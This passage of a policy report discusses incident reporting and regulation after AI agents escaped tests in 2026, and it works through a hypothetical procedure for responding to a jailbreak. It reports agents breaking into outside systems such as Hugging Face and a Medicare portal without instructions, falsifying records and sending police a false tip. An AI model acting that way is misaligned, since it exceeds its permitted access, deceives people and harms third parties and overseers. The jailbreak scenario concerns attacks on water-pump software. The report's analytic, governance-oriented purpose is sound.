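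The objection about affected third parties is stronger. In TechRadar, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and he believes the true number is over 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the organisations he names was training or testing an agent at the time, so the document was not mainly written for them.

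For example, he notes that under the practices, the developer should revoke the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel any access to its own systems that the agent obtained. He also notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, so a victim with 90-day logs would have had less than a week to save the oldest evidence.

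The practices tell developers to notify the third parties, who can treat the event as an ordinary break-in under existing guidance. But those third parties lack advice on problems particular to agents, such as how to search for notes that one agent left for another.

Some of that advice may come when NIST revises SP 800-61, its guide to computer security incidents. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, slides for NIST's May workshop, Nelson (2026) distinguishes AI as the target of an attack, which fits the existing definition, from AI as a deceiver that helps an attacker. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans a group where organisations can exchange lessons, and that it may update its guidance on keeping logs.

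### Immediate disclosure to the White House

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer says the task force is also looking at jailbreaks, so Michael's process could cover the attacks that the ten practices exclude.

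A requirement to report "immediately" doesn't specify when a company should have known about an incident. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't detect it for 72 days and told the police in early October. If Anthropic had been required to report immediately after detection, the police would have found out a few days earlier at most. To shorten the 72 days, the process would need to require companies to search for incidents, for example by checking, within a week, every message an agent sends outside its test.

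The choice of recipient could also discourage disclosure. Michael's department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, in a dispute about military uses of Claude. A company in that position may tell the department as little as it can. NASA's reporting system for pilots avoids this problem because NASA has no power over their licences.

It is also unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply, since by the end of November Fischer and Presta had found no federal law clearly requiring such reports. Congress could pass such a law. Senator Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act and the bipartisan bill that followed would create investigators, but those investigators would still need someone to tell them about incidents.

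On 18 November the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that its investigators had got attack-planning information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within 12 hours of testing each, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Anthropic pointed out that GAO hadn't measured whether the chatbots were more useful than an ordinary web search. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, called for stronger safeguards before release and for illegal activity to be reported to the police.

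### California's reading of its threshold

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. State officials said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI.

The definition largely explains their reading, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

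The rule on deceptive models leaves more room for argument. OpenAI's agents had falsified some records, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception wouldn't apply. But the falsified entries were minor, and officials could reasonably doubt that they showed the "materially increased" catastrophic risk the law requires. California probably read its law correctly, so its legislature, rather than its emergency office, would have to close the gap.

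Criminal law doesn't fill the gap either. Fischer and Presta explain that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access. When an agent breaks in without instructions, prosecutors may be unable to prove that anyone intended it.

### The EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office received a report from OpenAI about Hugging Face, as California did not. Its inquiries then developed as follows:

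- **Late August:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to leading developers, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.
- **7 September:** The Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki. Its spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).
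- **By 21 September:** The Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about its agents and RubyGems in May, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.
- **9 October:** The AI Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control, which the European Commission lists on its website.
- **14 October:** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.
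- **24 November:** The Commission received replies to two requests it had sent to each company, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, says that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily and that the Office judged them insufficient. The Commission's questions suggest what was missing: the number of incidents, which of them had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since. Even a detailed account of one attack wouldn't answer those questions.

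As of early December, the EU had opened no formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected proceedings to open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had found no breach of the Act. If proceedings begin, a regulation in force since 10 August lets a company see the file and answer the preliminary findings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

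The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, say this exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected" during testing. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

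Commission officials have given inconsistent accounts of when the rules apply. One said they don't apply during a test but do once the model escapes and affects the market, as it did with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But the Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run. Under the first account, the AI Office could demand an explanation after an escape but could not object beforehand to a badly isolated test.

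Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, concerned with placing things on the market, and that its application to unreleased models is unsettled. OpenAI's case is slightly easier for the Commission because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The exemption for unreleased models protects OpenAI less well for those agents.

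### Australia, Britain and China

One of OpenAI's agents had also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. If the government was notified 84 days after the breach, OpenAI took about 54 days to discover it and about 30 to report it. Under a duty to notify the victim within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have learned of the breach nearly four weeks earlier.

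OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to end. This admission supports the case for the two-stage reporting that EU cybersecurity law already requires.

In October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee how they would react to a warning from the security services or the UK's AI Security Institute, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would check the warning immediately and could pause a model's training or release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger.

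These are promises, so each company would still decide what it found convincing. Both men also said they couldn't always switch off a model that another company was hosting. A British procedure would therefore need the cooperation of cloud hosts.

China already had a general rule for cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour. The duty to report falls on the organisation whose network is affected, even though an AI developer whose agent broke into that network might know the cause long before the organisation does.

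### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that existing laws don't reliably lead to reports, investigations or shared lessons. It published its recommendations four weeks before the US practices, which are voluntary and address some of the same issues.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest equivalent in the US practices |
|---|---|
| Require developers to report near misses | Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA |
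| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The main subject is training and evaluation |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Outside auditors, if the company chooses to use them |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Logs that let an operator reconstruct what each agent did |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | A list that includes weights, environments and logs |
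| Test a safe harbour for candid, early reports | None, since voluntary guidance can't change a company's liability |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | An after-action report and checks before restart |

Attribution means establishing whose agent did something, which Hugging Face couldn't do when it discovered the attack. A mark identifying the operator would help if an agent couldn't remove or forge it.

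Most of these recommendations would extend work that careful developers already do. Three are more contentious, because near-miss reports would give officials more work, compulsory investigations would give outsiders more power, and safe harbour would give companies more protection.

### Would near-miss reports overwhelm officials?

Hoefer argues for collecting near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. The warnings at OpenAI support his argument. If OpenAI had reported the 27 June alert to an experienced outside office, that office would have had two weeks to ask why the test was still running.

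The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. If reporting were compulsory, officials might receive more reports than they could read. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, already say it needs more people.

The reporting burden depends on how a near miss is defined. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. If near misses were 100 times as common, the same review would produce about 300 reports, which a small office could handle. But if every attempt to open a blocked website counted, and agents made such an attempt in 5% of runs, the office would receive about 7,000. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" could cover either definition. A mandatory rule would therefore need a more specific trigger, such as an agent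 getting past one barrier before another stopped it.

Leaks are a further risk, because a near-miss report may describe a method that still works. California keeps its incident reports out of public records for a similar reason. Participants in NIST's workshop also worried about sensitive information in stored prompts and outputs. GAO published its study's findings but withheld the prompts and didn't say which chatbot gave which answers. A regulator could do the same and send the full details only to developers who have something to repair. This would protect the public from imitators, but users couldn't tell which product did worst.

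Even under a precise rule, some warnings would go unreported, because people don't report events they consider ordinary. In June, OpenAI's senior responders didn't realise why agents exchanging messages mattered. A short list of reportable near misses, like the NTSB's list of serious incidents, would reduce this problem because staff would know what to look for.

### Who would investigate, and who would pay?

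GovAI wants compulsory independent investigations because the voluntary one after the Hugging Face incident was too limited in scope to answer important questions. A public investigator with the power to demand evidence could have pursued those questions.

The supply of investigators seriously limits how many cases can be reviewed. If about half of the 30 to 80 cases in TechRadar's count reached outsiders, a rule covering every such case would have required 15 to 40 investigations in four months. The METR review occupied three people for weeks. GovAI's proposal covers only sufficiently serious cases, and that threshold would have to exclude most of these.

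Compulsory investigation could also be a burden for smaller firms. METR's analysis alone used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, a minor expense for a large developer but one that might bankrupt a start-up. Illinois has dealt with a similar problem by requiring yearly audits only from large developers. Exempting small firms from investigations would be a mistake, since their agents can do just as much damage to a victim. It would be better for a public body to pay, as the NTSB does for air accidents.

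Lawyers have reason to resist an open investigation. National Law Review notes that the US practices don't mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports, where appropriate, to preserve that protection. This is sensible advice for a client, but it could leave outside investigators with the logs but no explanation of them from the company.

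Benifei told Soares that the AI Office already has the power to run independent evaluations but needs political backing and expertise to use it. In the US, compulsory investigations would require Congress to act, and the president opposes regulating the industry. The EU is therefore more likely to try compulsory investigations first.

### Does safe harbour reward honesty or negligence?

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors as to safety researchers. A company that expects its report to be used in court may write as little as possible, so GovAI recommends testing a safe harbour for early and candid reports.

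The opposite worry is that a careless company could escape responsibility by confessing quickly. Pandit and the four members of the European Parliament already think accountability is too weak, because the EU dropped its plans for AI liability rules. They weren't discussing safe harbour, but a broad safe harbour would weaken accountability further. Gori asks whether a developer should be able to say it didn't want an escape to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

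Careful drafting of the law can meet much of this objection. The law could keep the report out of damages suits while leaving the logs and other facts available, much as US law separates the NTSB's findings from its factual reports. It could waive penalties only for minor mistakes, and exclude companies that hid evidence or ignored an earlier warning. Those terms might have protected OpenAI's description of its mistakes in a report on the Hugging Face attack, but not its decision to continue after the June alert.

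It is less clear that fear of lawsuits caused the delays of 2026. OpenAI explained its delays by saying that the wiki episode wasn't a security incident and that its investigation of the Australian breach wasn't finished. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Fischer and Presta. Companies may not admit that they fear being sued, but if their explanations are true, a deadline would have helped more than immunity.

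Fischer and Presta also observe that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into a system. If so, a safe harbour is of little use to them now, but could become more valuable if courts or legislatures strengthen liability. A small trial with a fixed end date is the best way to test a safe harbour. Officials could compare how quickly protected and unprotected companies report, and check whether the protected reports contain anything the companies would otherwise have left out.

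## The whole procedure worked through on one discovered risk

No single law or policy in 2026 covers every decision from the discovery of a dangerous flaw to the final public account. Existing rules and proposals contain most of the parts of a complete procedure, and a hypothetical case can test whether they fit together.

In this invented case, a company hosts an AI model that tens of millions of people use. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an outside researcher reports a jailbreak that makes the model find flaws in a remote-access program and write working attacks on them. Water companies use the program to control their pumps. The researcher doesn't know whether anyone else has found the jailbreak. The figures and deadlines are illustrations, and no authority has adopted them.

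### What exercises have taught governments

In June 2024 CISA held its first exercise with industry on AI incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that one benefit was that officials and companies learned whom to call. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together.

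*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risk.

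In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a US crisis exercise that they ran four times with different groups. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent for the attack. They also wanted a detailed plan that had been written before the crisis.

Exercises are better at revealing gaps than at proving that a plan works, because no participant risks losing a business. The AI exercises were also small. By comparison, Cyber Europe 2026, an exercise about attacks on railways and shipping, involved more than 5,000 people over two days, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. AI companies rehearse too. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* quotes OpenAI saying that its teams work through different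 scenarios, though much of the planning the article describes is about the political aftermath.

### The plan before hour 0

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where developers, cloud hosts, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps. It might find that the developer and the cyber agency each expect the other to warn the water companies.

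Companies have a reason to resist a fixed trigger, because it takes away their freedom to decide later. Mengesha suggests making them post a bond, which they lose if they fail to act on their own trigger. But a company could protect its bond by setting the trigger so high that nothing reaches it, so someone outside the company would have to approve the trigger.

In the invented case, the developer's plan names a duty officer, a response lead and their deputies. It also names an independent coordinator, who passes warnings between organisations, and a standing team of reviewers paid from public funds. To keep either side from getting its way by waiting, the restriction stays or becomes stricter if the developer misses a deadline, and becomes milder if the reviewers miss one, unless they give written reasons.

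### From hour 0 to day 90

| Deadline | Decision | Who takes it | Evidence needed | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Open a case? | Duty officer | The prompt, some answers and the model version | The coordinator opens the case and calls the chief executive |
| Hour 4 | Which temporary restriction? | Response lead | Rough estimates of the danger and of each restriction's cost | A targeted block starts automatically |
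| 2 hours after serious new evidence | Tighten the restriction? | Chief executive or a named deputy | Revised estimates | A suspension starts automatically |
| Hour 24 | Whom to notify? | Response lead | A search of the logs for the same technique | The coordinator notifies the government and the program's maker |
| Day 3 | Does the finding hold? | Reviewers | Repeated runs on a preserved copy, and the same tasks on other tools | A suspension becomes a block, unless the reviewers give written reasons |
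| Day 7 | Which lasting repair, and what test must it pass? | Response lead for the repair, reviewers for the test | Early results for each possible repair | If the developer is late, the block stays; if the reviewers are late, a standard test from the plan applies |
| Day 30 | Can the block end? | Reviewers | Results of the test | If the developer is late, the block stays and it must publish the reason; if the reviewers are late, vetted security professionals regain access |
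| Day 90 | What to publish? | Developer and reviewers, separately | The record of every decision | Whoever is ready publishes alone |

The automatic steps work like the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast, a model The Future Society recommends copying. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

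The early deadlines are too short for the thorough analysis the Frontier Model Forum wants, but they require only a temporary decision. The explanation can follow weeks later.

The case then goes as follows:

- **Hour 1:** The duty officer opens a case, saves a copy of the model with its filters and instructions, and locks the logs.
- **Hour 4:** The response lead blocks requests about attacking remote-access software.
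- **Hour 18:** An engineer who is testing variations of the jailbreak gets what looks like an attack on the software that controls electricity substations. Nobody knows whether it would work.
- **Hour 20:** The chief executive suspends the whole model.
- **Hour 24:** The log search finds three accounts that used the jailbreak. One of them entered a Dutch water company's control network but changed nothing. The developer closes the accounts and calls the water company.
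- **Day 3:** The reviewers confirm the attacks on the pump software. The substation attack fails on real equipment, so the suspension ends and the block returns.
- **Day 21:** A new classifier passes the reviewers' test, and the block ends.
- **Day 90:** The developer and the reviewers publish their accounts.

### Choosing between a block and a suspension

At hour 4 and again at hour 20, the developer compares the expected daily loss under each option:

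Expected daily loss = *q* × *H* × (1 − *e*) + *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the report is right, and *H* is the daily harm if it is, beyond what other tools already allow. *e* is the share of that harm that a restriction removes, and *C* is the daily burden it places on everyone. The best option has the lowest total.

The response lead sets *q* at 0.3, because 15 of the developer's last 50 comparable reports proved right. At hour 4 the estimate of *H* is $10 million, based on five extra successful attacks a day at $2 million each. The possible substation attack raises the estimate to $1 billion, based on a 1% chance each day of a blackout that would cost $100 billion. The engineer's finding is as uncertain as the original report, so *q* stays at 0.3.

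| Option | *e* | *C* | Expected daily loss if *H* = $10m | Expected daily loss if *H* = $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | $0 | $3m | $300m |
| Targeted block | 0.9 | $1m | **$1.3m** | $31m |
| Full suspension | 1 | $20m | $20m | **$20m** |

The block is best at hour 4 and the suspension at hour 20. The two cost the same when 0.3 × *H* × 0.1 + $1m = $20m, which gives *H* = $19m ÷ 0.03, or about $633 million. If *H* is below about $3.7 million, even the block costs more than it saves.

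The developer therefore needs only a good idea of whether *H* is above or below $633 million, though even that may be difficult to get. Paris Peace Forum (2026) considers the lack of evidence about actual misuse the most important gap in governing AI cyberattacks, and asks how much capability AI adds for attackers.

If *H* could be anywhere from $100 million to $2 billion, the developer can compare the most that each choice could waste. Suspending the model wastes $16 million a day if *H* is $100 million, because the block would have cost $4 million. Choosing the block wastes $41 million a day if *H* is $2 billion. Suspending the model for a few days is therefore the safer choice.

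A quick check can also change the answer. Suppose the developer's engineers would repeat a true finding 80% of the time and wrongly think they had repeated a false one 10% of the time. If they try and fail, *q* drops from 0.3 to about 0.09 (0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9)). The block then becomes the best option at *H* = $1 billion, with an expected loss of $9.7 million a day. At *H* = $10 million, no action becomes slightly better than the block.

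The choice also depends on how effective the block is. At *H* = $1 billion, a block that removes 94% of the harm instead of 90% has a lower expected loss than the suspension. A developer could also prepare an option between the two, such as sending every cybersecurity request to an older model. If that removed 97% of the harm and cost $4 million a day, the expected loss would be $13 million, less than either. The developer in the case had not prepared this option, so it had to suspend the model.

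By day 3, *q* is close to 1 for the pump attacks, but *H* is back to $10 million. The block now has an expected loss of $2 million a day, compared with $10 million for no action and $20 million for the suspension. The 52-hour suspension cost about $41 million more than the block would have and prevented very little. It was still the right decision at hour 20, when it removed an expected $30 million of harm a day for an extra $19 million a day.

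### Where the sum fails

The sum treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, although society can absorb the smaller loss much more easily. Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. If the true daily chance of a blackout is 0.1%, *H* is $100 million and the block is best.

For irreversible harms, the plan lets the chief executive suspend the model for up to three days, even if the sum favours a block. The developer must then give the reviewers its evidence for the probability and size of the harm.

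Gomez and colleagues judge reversibility by asking whether responders can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. A water company, for example, may be able to rebuild its servers within a week but can't undo the harm to people its water has poisoned.

Some harms also have no agreed value. A stolen medical record and a day without clean water are hard to measure on the same scale, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that any such scale involves value judgements. In their tests, the sexualised images from Grok reached only the middle severity level in several categories, and their method could not add those scores together. The response lead should list harms without an agreed value next to the sum and explain in writing whether they changed the decision.

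The costs and benefits also fall on different people. Suppose the developer would bear 1% of the harm and a quarter of the cost of any restriction. At *H* = $1 billion, the block would cost the developer about $0.55 million a day and the suspension $5 million. A developer that considered only its own losses would choose the block, although total losses would be lower with the suspension. The reviewers therefore have to redo the calculation with outsiders' losses included, and they should also count what defenders lose during a suspension.

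### Who is told what, and when

| Audience | First message | What they learn | What the developer holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Hour 4 | Which requests the model refuses, what still works and the next review date | The jailbreak, on the same terms as for the public |
| Affected parties | Hour 24, or within 2 hours of the developer identifying a victim | The program's maker gets the flaws; victims get times, network addresses and the attacker's actions | The jailbreak, and other victims' names unless they agree |
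| Other developers | Hour 24 | A description of the behaviour | The exact prompt, until day 3, and after that from any developer whose model it doesn't affect |
| Government | Hour 24 | The finding, the estimates, the known victims and the restriction | Customers' conversations, unless an investigation legally requires them |
| Reviewers | Hour 24 | The prompt, the logs and supervised use of the preserved model | Customers' identities, unless the reviewers need them |
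| Public | Hour 20, with the suspension | The restriction, its general reason, the reviewers' names and the date of the next update | The general method until every affected developer has a repair, or day 90 at the latest; the exact prompt for as long as it works on a hosted model |

If the law requires an earlier notice, the legal deadline applies instead.

The officials in the European exercises found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence. The water companies therefore get instructions, such as disconnecting the remote-access program from the internet until its maker has fixed it. The public doesn't get the program's name until a fix is available.

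Many customers use the model through another company's product and may never see the developer's notice. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms for notifying customers of incidents. In this case, the developer's contracts require resellers to pass on each notice within four hours.

Messages to other developers go through the coordinator. This reduces the number of people who see the prompt, and it may reassure companies that worry about breaking competition law by sharing information with rivals. The Future Society recommends a legal exemption for sharing safety information, which would address that worry more reliably.

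If another company's model is still vulnerable on day 90, the public account describes the weakness in general terms and names that company. The company will object, but its users need to know that the model is vulnerable.

### When other countries need to know

By hour 24 the case involves at least two countries. Gomez and colleagues have published criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident, issue an alert or discard it. Escalation is for international coordination, and an alert is for sharing information or offering help.

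An incident escalates immediately if a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals its weights, or if its developer loses control of it. An incident also escalates if it causes severe harm that spreads across borders. The break-in at the Dutch water company did no damage, so the case would probably be an alert. Assessors could disagree, because Gomez and colleagues decided to escalate the case of a real cyber espionage campaign that used an AI model.

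Officials need a definition of "severe" that they can apply in minutes. Gomez and colleagues point to EU rules for financial companies, which use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, two or more affected EU countries, or losses above €100,000. A government could adapt these for water supplies so its ministers wouldn't have to repeat the debate from the European exercises.

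The cyber agency in the developer's country has until hour 30 to decide whether to alert other governments. It needs the log search results and a list of countries where water companies use the program. If it misses the deadline, the coordinator sends a technical warning directly to the cyber response teams in those countries.

The officials in the European exercises debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more broadly, even with possible adversaries. The answer can depend on the information. Signs of a break-in mainly help defenders, so the agency should share them with every country at risk. It should send the jailbreak only to governments that will test it on models developed in their own country.

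The first warning should not accuse anyone. Smith and colleagues found that people's preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could cause a serious dispute between countries. Responders also don't need to identify the attacker before they ask for help. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because responders rarely know it at the start.

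### Reviewing and ending each restriction

| Restriction | Review date | Exit test | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted block | Every 7 days | The repaired model passes the reviewers' test | A user who needs the blocked function for legitimate work gets an answer within 2 working days |
| Full suspension | Within 3 days, then every 3 days | A milder option has a lower expected loss on the reviewers' figures | The developer or a customer gets a decision from an independent panel within 48 hours |
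| Closed account | After 30 days | The account holder proves that the work was authorised | Someone who didn't close the account reviews the decision within 5 working days |

The restriction stays in place during an appeal. If the panel misses its deadline, the suspension becomes a block. The researcher and the water companies can appeal too, because they may think the developer has lifted a restriction too early.

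To pass the reviewers' test of the block, the model must produce no useful attack in 740 attempts with the original jailbreak and agreed variations. The new classifier must also refuse no more than 1% of a sample of ordinary programming requests, so that the developer can't pass by refusing everything.

Each test uses 740 attempts to allow for a second try. If the jailbreak still worked once in 200 attempts, a test of 600 attempts would miss it about 5% of the time, and a developer that could take the test twice would have almost a 10% chance of passing at least once. With 740 attempts per test, that chance falls to about 5%. In this case, the classifier lets four attacks through on day 14 and none on day 21. The reviewers use new variations for the second test because the developer could have trained the classifier on the old ones.

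### The same case with published weights

If the developer had published the model's weights, it could use few or none of the usual restrictions, as Tech Policy Press (2024) points out. It could still stop new downloads and ask cloud hosts to restrict the copies they run. The software's makers and users could also make emergency repairs.

With *q* = 0.3 and *H* = $1 billion again, the options might look like this:

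| Option | *e* | *C* | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | $0 | $300m |
| Stop downloads and restrict hosted copies | 0.1 | $2m | $272m |
| Make emergency repairs to the software under attack | 0.6 | $5m | $125m |
| Do both | 0.64 | $7m | **$115m** |

The best option still leaves an expected loss almost six times as high as suspending a hosted model would. At *H* = $10 million, neither measure is worth its cost, and a warning with ordinary repairs would be enough.

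The developer also warns the program's maker and the water companies earlier, at hour 4 instead of hour 24, because their repairs are now the main way to contain the danger. The developer has no complete logs, so each water company has to search its own network for intruders. The reviewers' job is easier in one respect, because they can download the model and start testing without the developer's permission.

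Keeping the jailbreak secret also achieves less, because a skilled user can train the safeguards out of a downloaded copy. It is more important to keep the software flaws secret until the makers have fixed them.

The stop on downloads is reviewed every week, and researchers who need the model can appeal to the independent panel for a decision within five working days. The stop ends when 95% of the exposed water companies have installed the repair. Copies already downloaded will still work after that, so the developer has to tell the public that the model can still help attackers find other flaws.

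In the European exercises, after the officials had discussed FlowGPT, the organisers introduced a competitor with published weights, equal abilities and few safeguards. If such a competitor appeared during the suspension in the invented case, attackers could get the same help elsewhere and the hosted model's *H* would fall towards zero. The sum would then favour lifting the suspension, even though the water companies would be in more danger and need their repairs sooner.
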